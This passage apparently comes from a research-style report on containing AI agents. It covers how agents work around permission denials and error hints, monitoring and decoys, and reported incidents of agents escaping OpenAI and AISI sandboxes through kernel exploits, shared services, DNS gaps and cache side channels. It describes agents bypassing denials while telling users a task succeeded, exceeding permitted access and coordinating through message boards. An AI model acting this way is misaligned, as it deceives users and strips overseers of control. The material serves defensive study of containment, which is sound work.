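The researchers repeated the test with real software and an older model, GPT-4o mini. Without a hint, the model respected the denial in all ten runs. With a hint, it worked around the denial in nine of ten, and each time it told the user that the task had succeeded and didn't mention the denial. It never used the tool named in the hint in those nine runs. The model seems to have inferred from the hint that the goal was still achievable and then found its own workaround, so removing the named tool wouldn't have helped.

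Two newer models received only nine denials in this setup and never worked around one. But in 21 of their 40 runs, they reached the forbidden result without triggering a denial, because the rule covered only one tool, and rewording the denial message can't prevent that.

All of these models were low-cost, and the researchers turned reasoning off for several. More capable models may respond differently, but newer models weren't reliably safer in the main study. GPT-6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model tested, bypassed 75% of denials that contained a hint.

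Hints like these are already common. Of the 99 most downloaded Model Context Protocol servers on one software registry, at least 26 return recovery hints with their failures, and in three of them a refusal or access error suggests another route. Of the 403 denial messages the researchers collected from public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, at least 62 suggested another way to continue. Most of this advice was harmless, but some came with security rules.

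### Removing hints from denials

The same study compared several defences on four of the models, three that followed hints and one that resisted them. The table shows how often agents worked around high-risk denials and how often they recovered from faults.

| Change | High-risk denials worked around | Faults recovered from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Remove hints from every failure | 18% | 34% |
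| Remove hints from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Remove hints from denials and remember what was denied | 0% | 82% |
| Label denials clearly and mark hints as advice for faults | 44% | 77% |
| Tell the agent not to work around denials | 39% | 71% |
| Have a second model review each call | 7% | 9% |

Removing hints from every failure was no safer than removing them only from denials, and it cut recovery by more than half. This is the clearest measurement of the harm from making all errors sparse.

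The remaining 18% came from agents that found another way by themselves. To stop them, the harness recorded each denied result and refused any later call that would produce it. The zero follows from this design, because each scenario came with a test that recognised the forbidden result. A company would have to write such tests itself, which is harder than blocking a tool by name. The harness didn't block honest recovery, however. In 516 runs with faults, it never refused a call because of this record.

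Removing the hints still matters when the harness has a memory, because an agent that makes fewer forbidden attempts is less likely to find one that the memory doesn't recognise. With the memory alone, the harness had to refuse a later call in 61% of denial runs, and removing the hints as well reduced this to 15%.

The second model did badly because it read the same text as the agent and had the same difficulty telling denials from faults. It blocked 90% of the calls that followed a denial, but also 88% of those that followed a fault.

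### Does silence stop probing?

A system could go further and refuse without giving a reason. In *From Denial to Detour*, this made agents more likely to try another tool than an explicit denial did. With no hint, the nine models used the second tool after an average of 16% of explicit denials, 44% of faults and 46% of failures with no stated reason. The agents treated an unexplained failure like a fault, so hiding the reason for a denial removed most of its deterrent effect.

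*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger agents under undisclosed restrictions. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, the operating system limited network access, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents saw only ordinary system errors when they hit a limit.

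Few agents gave up. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under this policy, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that stopped early only rose from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 denials each, so agents often kept trying after the first one.

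This persistence was often useful. Davidovich and colleagues had checked that the 82 tasks had solutions within the policy, and an agent that stopped at the first error would have missed them. But seven other tasks were impossible under the policy, and the errors didn't indicate this. The researchers also read 200 runs of one model on two tasks. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both, and they found that nearly all the extra cost came from building a replacement for whatever the policy had blocked.

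The study had no comparison group that received explanations, so it can't show whether the lack of explanation made the agents more persistent. A small experiment in *Same Error, Different Recovery* comes closer to testing this. A coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the ordinary error, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests with one model and 3.8 with another. It sometimes invented the data and didn't always report the problem. When an added note said that retrying or changing the call wouldn't help and told the agent to inform the user, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Telling an agent to stop is also recovery advice, and it reveals very little about the system.

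An unexplained block can also reveal that a control exists. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents inferred from blocked actions alone that something was monitoring them.

None of these studies counted calls made only to learn about the surrounding system, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that silence is a poor way to stop an honest agent from looking further. An attacker will keep probing whatever the message says, though a sparse reply at least limits what each attempt reveals. A designer who doesn't know which of the two is reading the error can say clearly that the action is forbidden and that the agent should stop, without suggesting alternatives.

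Operators can also tell agents about restrictions in advance, as Codex does with its message about permissions. An honest agent then doesn't have to discover the rules by breaking them. But an attacker who gains control of the agent also learns the restrictions.

### What a clear denial gives away

Even a clear denial with no hint can leak information. Chinaei describes an agent that tries to read a protected file because hidden instructions told it to. The security software refuses, but the refusal shows that the file exists, and the agent mentions this in a message to an outsider. Software that tracks where data goes doesn't detect the leak, because no data from the file reached the agent.

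One such fact may not matter much, but the agent can collect many. Each allow-or-deny reply carries at most 1 bit, so 20 replies can distinguish up to about a million sets of permissions.

Chinaei's proposed defence keeps a record of denials and treats the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by the latest denial. If that call would send information out, the software can block it. The check takes less than a millisecond, but it can miss a leak that happens several calls later. It could also stop an honest agent from emailing an administrator to ask for access. Chinaei tested the defence on three hand-built scenarios without a frontier model, so nobody knows how often it would raise false alarms in real work.

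### Hiding whether something exists

A designer can avoid this leak by returning the same reply whether a resource is absent or forbidden. TLS developers took this approach with padding errors. It fails if another tool reveals that the forbidden resource exists, such as a search tool that still lists a protected file.

To an agent, "not found" looks like a fault, so the agent may try other spellings or folders, or report that the file doesn't exist. The user then has no reason to ask for access, and might make a decision assuming there is no such document.

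One compromise is a message such as "This file does not exist or you do not have access to it. Tell the user." It is accurate in both cases and doesn't reveal which one applies. The more often agents get names wrong, the more tasks it interrupts unnecessarily. If 95 of every 100 such failures are misspelled names, the message would interrupt 95 tasks that the agent could probably have completed, to stop it searching in the other five. None of the studies here tested this wording.

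Identical replies therefore make most sense when the existence of something is itself a secret, like the merger plan in the earlier example. For most files in a company archive, existence isn't secret, and a plain refusal would do less harm.

### Reference numbers and private logs

A designer can also give the agent a short message with a reference number and keep the technical details in a log. An engineer can look up the number and see exactly what happened, but the agent can't, so it depends on a person for any problem the message doesn't explain. This conflicts directly with Anthropic's advice against opaque codes, though the designer can reduce this dependence by adding the kind of failure and, for an invalid input, the value to correct.

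The numbers should be random. If they go up by one with each error, an agent that causes two errors an hour apart can subtract one number from the other and learn how many errors the system recorded in between.

The details stay hidden only if the agent can't read the log. Coding agents often need logs to find bugs, and a reference number lets them find the right entry immediately. An operator could let such an agent read the log of the program it is repairing but not the log of the software that enforces its permissions.

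Deleting detailed errors from an agent's conversation once it has dealt with them can backfire, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery*. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when it saw the original exchange, but after only 2% when the software replaced the failed call with a note that described the error and advised the model to stop. Keeping the failed call and adding the same note after it raised the rate to 100%. Most other models showed much smaller differences, so operators would need to test the model they use.

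### Response times and rate limits

Identical error messages can still take different amounts of time to arrive. A designer can remove this difference by holding every reply until a fixed time has passed. Random delays only force an attacker to take more measurements. However, a fixed time makes every call as slow as the slowest one. If an unknown file takes 20 milliseconds to reject and a forbidden one takes 200, fixed timing adds 180 milliseconds to each rejection of an unknown file, or 54 seconds over 300 of them. Any reply that takes longer than the fixed time will still stand out.

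Web users would notice such delays, but they matter less for agents because the model often takes longer than that to choose its next call. The benefit may also be small, since many agents can't measure response times precisely. Fixed timing is more useful when an agent can run its own code against the service.

Rate limits restrict the number of attempts but not what each reply reveals, so they work best when replies reveal little. An agent that checks 1,024 folders one at a time has about a 10% chance of finding the right one within 100 tries. If each reply rules out half of the remaining folders, the agent needs only ten tries, and a limit of 100 doesn't stop it.

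A strict limit on denials would also interrupt legitimate work. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, about two thirds of the runs with complete records under the strictest policy had no denials, so a limit wouldn't have affected them. But the runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials, so a limit of ten would have stopped many agents that were looking for a permitted solution.

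The operator also has to decide whether to limit failures for each agent or for the whole group. If 700 agents share what they find, as in the Hugging Face attack, a limit of 100 failures each still allows 70,000 in total. A group limit prevents this, but one malfunctioning agent could then use it up for all the others.

### Separating faults from denials

The results in *From Denial to Detour* favour detailed help after faults and a short, clear refusal after denials. The software that writes the message therefore has to distinguish faults from denials. The harness can do this when it refuses a call itself, but if a tool or remote service checks permissions, the harness may receive only text.

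Current software often doesn't clearly distinguish denials from other errors. The researchers read the source code of OpenAI's Agents SDK and Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that all three harnesses return denials to the model in the same form as other errors. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites an audit of Model Context Protocol servers in which the standard fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberate failures but never gave the cause or a fix. Guessing the cause from the error text can make things worse, because an agent wrongly told that a denial is temporary will keep trying.

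Advice after a real fault isn't always safe either. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and an agent that follows advice to retry could pay twice. A tool should suggest retrying only if repeating the action is harmless or something else prevents duplicates.

Giving hints for faults but not for denials also lets an agent recognise a denial by the missing hint, even if the rest of the message is the same. A designer therefore can't treat faults and denials differently and also hide whether a resource exists. The designer has to choose for each resource, using identical replies for the few whose existence is secret and clear denials for the rest.

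### Shared error logs

All these options control what one agent sees, but agents that work together often share a log or a memory, where they can read errors returned to agents with more access. Suppose one agent has access to a customer database and another handles incoming email. A query fails, the first agent gets an error containing table names, and the harness writes the error to a shared log. The email agent can now read the table names even though it never had access to the database, and so can an attacker who takes control of it through a malicious email.

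Shared logs can also spread recovery hints. In *From Denial to Detour*, a hint in an unrelated tool's result was about as effective as one in the denial itself. The seven models that followed hints worked around 47–97% of denials this way. A hint logged after one agent's fault can have the same effect if another agent reads it after a denial. Removing hints from denials doesn't prevent this, but the memory of denied results does if it covers every agent involved.

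An attacker might also plant instructions in the log by causing an error that quotes the attacker's text. The study cites research showing that agents are more likely to follow instructions in error messages than the same instructions in successful results.

Existing security frameworks give little help with this kind of problem. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 of them on how well they cover threats to multi-agent systems. Coverage of data leakage averaged 1.34 on a three-point scale, the second-lowest score of nine categories.

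An operator can let agents write to a shared log but not read it, or show each agent only the entries from systems it is already allowed to use. Each agent may then have to discover the same broken service for itself. A shared notice that the service is down, without the error text, would prevent most of this repetition.

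## What should containment rest on if an agent can map its surroundings?

Leaving a detail out of an error message helps only if the agent can't find it elsewhere, and in AISI's experiment with OpenClaw the agent often could. Anyone who runs agents therefore has to decide how much of a sandbox's security can depend on the agent not knowing how the sandbox works, the same question cryptographers faced long before there were computers.

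### The dispute over secrecy

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtains its design. Only the key should have to be secret, because an army can change a key in minutes but can't replace its cipher system whenever someone loses a manual. NIST's guide to server security, SP 800-123, likewise advises against relying on the secrecy of a system's implementation or components.

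By this standard, a firewall rule that lets an agent contact only one address is a good defence, because it works just as well if the agent has read the rule. Relying on an unadvertised address to protect a database with no password is a bad defence, because anyone who sees the address in an error message can use the database. In the OpenClaw experiment, hiding addresses failed once the agent found another copy of them, while AISI's later firewall rules didn't depend on hiding anything.

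The usual reply to Kerckhoffs is that secrecy still slows an attacker down and gives the defender more chances to notice. Suppose each connection to an internal machine has a 2% chance of alerting someone. An attacker who knows where the database is needs only one connection, but one who has to try 100 machines has an 87% chance of setting off at least one alert, if the chances are independent. The benefit disappears if nobody acts on the alert, or if the attacker can read the address in a local file.

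The two positions are compatible as long as the system would still be safe if the secret became known. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, accordingly lists decoys and ways of misleading attackers alongside access controls.

### Decoys against people and language models

The best evidence that uncertainty slows human attackers comes from the Tularosa Study, in which more than 130 professional red teamers (people paid to test systems by attacking them) tried to break into a test network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they warned participants that it might. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* found that combining decoys with the warning had the greatest effect on the attackers' behaviour. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that participants who merely heard that deception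 was possible made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

Language models are much better at recognizing honeypots, decoy systems built to attract attackers, when they are told what to look for. Cordeiro and colleagues compared two versions of an automated attacker that used the same models, targets and tools. Only one version's prompt explained the known signs of a honeypot. Across three models and 1,544 attack reports, that version correctly identified 97% of the honeypots, while the other identified 19%. The informed version mistook the real service for a honeypot 0.7% of the time.

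The informed and uninformed models encountered the telltale signs about equally often, so the uninformed ones had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. The human and machine results don't directly contradict each other, because the red teamers learned only that decoys might exist, while the informed models got instructions for spotting them. But a defence that fails once somebody puts published information into a prompt depends on secrecy in the way Kerckhoffs warned against.

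Decoys can protect the real service as well as waste an attacker's time. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that sends every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the service. In the experiments, the real targets stayed intact and every confirmed break-in happened on the copy. This can protect a service with a flaw its owner hasn't fixed yet, provided the system recognises the attacker before the attack succeeds.

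Most studies of decoys don't show how much an ordinary repair would have achieved. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, measured this with a small language model and a mock records service that leaked a real access key through a debugging page. The model had 20 attempts to steal the records under each of three conditions:

| Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
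| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Serves a fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Repairing the leak prevented every theft. Adding the decoy gave no further measurable protection, but it did identify the attacker, which the repair alone couldn't do. In an earlier trial with a different model, Ghifiardi put decoys next to the real leak, and the model ignored them and took the records in six requests. These trials used small models against a single artificial target. Zero thefts in 20 attempts is also compatible with a true theft rate of up to 16%.

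### How a shared service defeats an internet block

The sandboxes in the Hugging Face incident had no direct internet access. Their agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them contact an internal service that could download packages from the internet. When an agent requested a package, the firewall allowed two separate connections, one from the sandbox to the service and one from the service to the internet.

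This arrangement is safe only while the service controls what it downloads. If a flaw lets the agent choose the address, the agent can reach the internet through the service. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The block on direct access still works, but every sandbox connected to the service can now get around it. A defender therefore has to check where each permitted service can connect, and where those systems can connect in turn.

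A shared service also links the sandboxes to each other, which is how the agents got a message board. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credentials for the service, which makes it harder to tell from the logs which agent did what.

An agent can also affect later agents, because stopping it doesn't necessarily remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents, since stopped, had left in a readable part of the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. On 9 July, an agent had replaced the service's stored copy of a trusted test program with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran that version.

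An agent can get out of a sandbox even through the service that looks up internet addresses. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September, two months after the company began tightening its sandboxes. An internal research model had to identify a person from clues in blogs, a task that did not involve testing network defences. When its search was blocked, the model used a gap in the filtering of address lookups to contact an outside chatbot.

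### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes, and it later removed the package service from that environment. Its August technical report describes a more permanent design that assumes agents will sometimes take over a sandbox, a supporting service or a whole machine.

High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines. Containers on the same computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent can escape its container by exploiting a flaw in the kernel. Agents did this on 19 July, using a publicly known flaw to take control of the host computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel still has to get through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

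These workloads also have two independent layers of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and one across its cluster of machines. An agent that takes over its sandbox might be able to change the sandbox restrictions, but the cluster restrictions still apply. If each layer had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail together 0.01% of the time. If one stolen administrator password could switch off both, the second layer would add little. OpenAI has added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, because agents with stolen credentials had created new entry points that could have exposed internal systems to the internet.

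OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that remain. It has barred high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. It is also adding tripwires, including decoys, and building tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type at once.

Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI ended internet access during frontier training. Models now practise searching on an offline imitation of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company also used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. They found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

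In one of these tests, agents in separate virtual machines had no network connection and no shared files they could write to. They still exchanged messages through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the machines shared. One agent changed what was in the cache, and another detected the change from how long it took to read data. According to 机器之心, most such channels were slow and hard to use, and in most of the tests the agents were told which channel to use or how to encode the messages.

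That help makes the tests poor evidence of what agents would do unprompted, but containment tests should provide it. Kerckhoffs's principle implies that testers should give the attacking agent the design and see whether the boundary holds. If it does, it should also hold against an agent that has to work out the design itself.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, two weeks before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in its research environment. In a port sweep, a program tries many ports or machines to see which ones respond. Most attempts usually fail, and those failures give the program information but can also show a defender that somebody is exploring.

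OpenAI's responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and they kept using it until it failed on 4 July.

The port sweep should have been alarming because the agents were exploring OpenAI's research environment rather than the program they had to attack. The sweep alone might not have been, since a hacking test is supposed to produce them. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, going back to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board.

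Another, smaller sign appeared after OpenAI rebuilt the service. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed. About 35 hours later, agents got through. An alarm triggered only by successful connections would have missed the failed attempts.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company has since introduced. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read its tool calls and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing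 power as the monitored models.

OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But it tested the system on an incident it had already studied, after improving its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an incident that unfolds differently. The June alert came much earlier than the hypothetical one, and the evaluation continued anyway. The new rule on pausing may therefore matter more than faster detection.

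AISI's own incident in July shows the opposite problem. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but its security team noticed them only on the 28th, when general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. It is now building a system to monitor evaluations in real time and block actions that go too far.

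### Failed calls and false alarms

Honest agents also produce many failed calls. In Ghosh's experiment, about 2.5% of the honest runs tried to use a network that wasn't there. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day, and ten of them explore systems they have no reason to touch. An alarm goes off whenever an agent attempts a forbidden connection. If the alarm catches nine of the ten and flags 2.5% of the others, staff will get about 259 alerts a day, of which only nine will come from the exploring agents. Spending 30 minutes on each alert would take about 130 hours of staff time a day.

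The pattern of failures is often more informative than the number. An agent debugging a database connection might fail 40 times at the same address, while one mapping the network might try 40 addresses once each. A monitor can also check whether the task gives the agent any reason to contact those machines. These checks are harder to apply to a group. If 40 agents each try one address and share their results, none of them looks unusual alone, so the monitor has to combine their records.

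Some probing produces no failures. OpenClaw got most of its information by reading files, and OpenAI's agents built their first message board with valid credentials. Counting failed calls can reveal an agent that is guessing, but it's much less likely to reveal one that already has a good map of its surroundings.

Decoys should cause fewer false alarms because legitimate users rarely have a reason to touch them, but that assumption is weaker for agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but used a fake one it found instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as blocking only the client that used the decoy, for 15 minutes. In a separate cloud test, the system blocked an attacker within about 0.3 seconds after it logged in to a decoy, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its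 requests.

OpenAI's August reports don't give the false-alarm rate of its new monitors. That rate will largely determine whether staff can follow the rule on pausing, because a team that gets hundreds of false alarms a day will be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

### Repairing tasks and stating limits

Monitoring catches agents already looking for a way around an obstacle, but operators can also remove some obstacles beforehand. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. When a solution is known, the simplest check is to run it in the real sandbox before any agent gets the task. This would have shown that OpenAI's spreadsheet task needed files that the sandbox blocked.

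This check isn't possible for every task. Some ExploitGym tasks may have no known solution, so a developer can't tell whether they are impossible or just very hard. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it difficult to ensure that every problem in a large training run is solvable as intended. A tool can also break halfway through a task that passed the check.

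Agents therefore need an acceptable way to stop. Giving GPT-5 one greatly reduced its cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The size of the reward for reporting a broken task affects whether an agent tries, reports or cheats. Suppose solving a task earns 1 point and reporting it as broken earns 0.2. An agent with a 50% chance of solving it honestly does better by trying, while one with a 1% chance does better by reporting. Reporting also beats a cheat that works 2% of the time, but not one that works 30%, so the grader still has to penalise cheating. If reporting earned nearly a full point whether or not the task was broken, the agent would learn to give up on anything difficult. Rewarding only correct reports avoids this, but requires somebody to know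 which tasks are broken.

Agents also need to know what they are allowed to do. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks its incident may have happened partly because the prompt didn't explain how agents could use the internet. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

A statement of scope should specify what the agent may do, not just describe the network. A misconfiguration in Irregular's test made "You have no internet access" false, but an instruction to contact only certain machines would still have applied. That instruction would have needed to identify the machines by IP address, because a real website had the same name as the fictional target.

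In AISI's simulation, an explicit ban made Claude Mythos 5 attack much less often but didn't stop it completely, so a sandbox can't rely on instructions alone.

### OpenAI's test of its production prompt

OpenAI has reported a larger effect from instructions and software together. After the Hugging Face incident, it created an evaluation that measures how often models compromise systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and system prompt from one of OpenAI's products, instead of the simpler prompts it uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI's technical report calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. The Codex prompt encourages models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

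If the effect is real, evaluators could easily adopt at least the instructions about scope without switching off the hacking ability they want to measure. But OpenAI's reports don't give the underlying rates or the number of runs, and "can drop" doesn't specify the typical reduction. The prompt and the harness changed together, so we can't tell from the comparison which one made the difference. OpenAI also designed the test, ran it on its own models and has an interest in showing that its products are safer than the setup that failed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but their investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July, before this evaluation existed.

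OpenAI also tested the system that reviews risky actions in Codex before they run, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The reports don't include the number of harmless actions it would have flagged. In *From Denial to Detour*, a second model that reviewed each call blocked 88% of the calls that followed an ordinary fault, although it was a different system with a different job.

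Even a hundredfold reduction in attacks may leave too many when a company runs agents on a large scale. If 700 out of 20,000 agents attack an outside system, the rate is 3.5%. Cutting that to 0.035% still leaves seven attackers, and one of them could find a way out and share it with the rest. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.035% would take about 8,600 runs without an attack. OpenAI also doesn't state in its reports whether the agents in its new evaluation could receive messages from other agents. Such messages helped draw hundreds of agents into the July attack.
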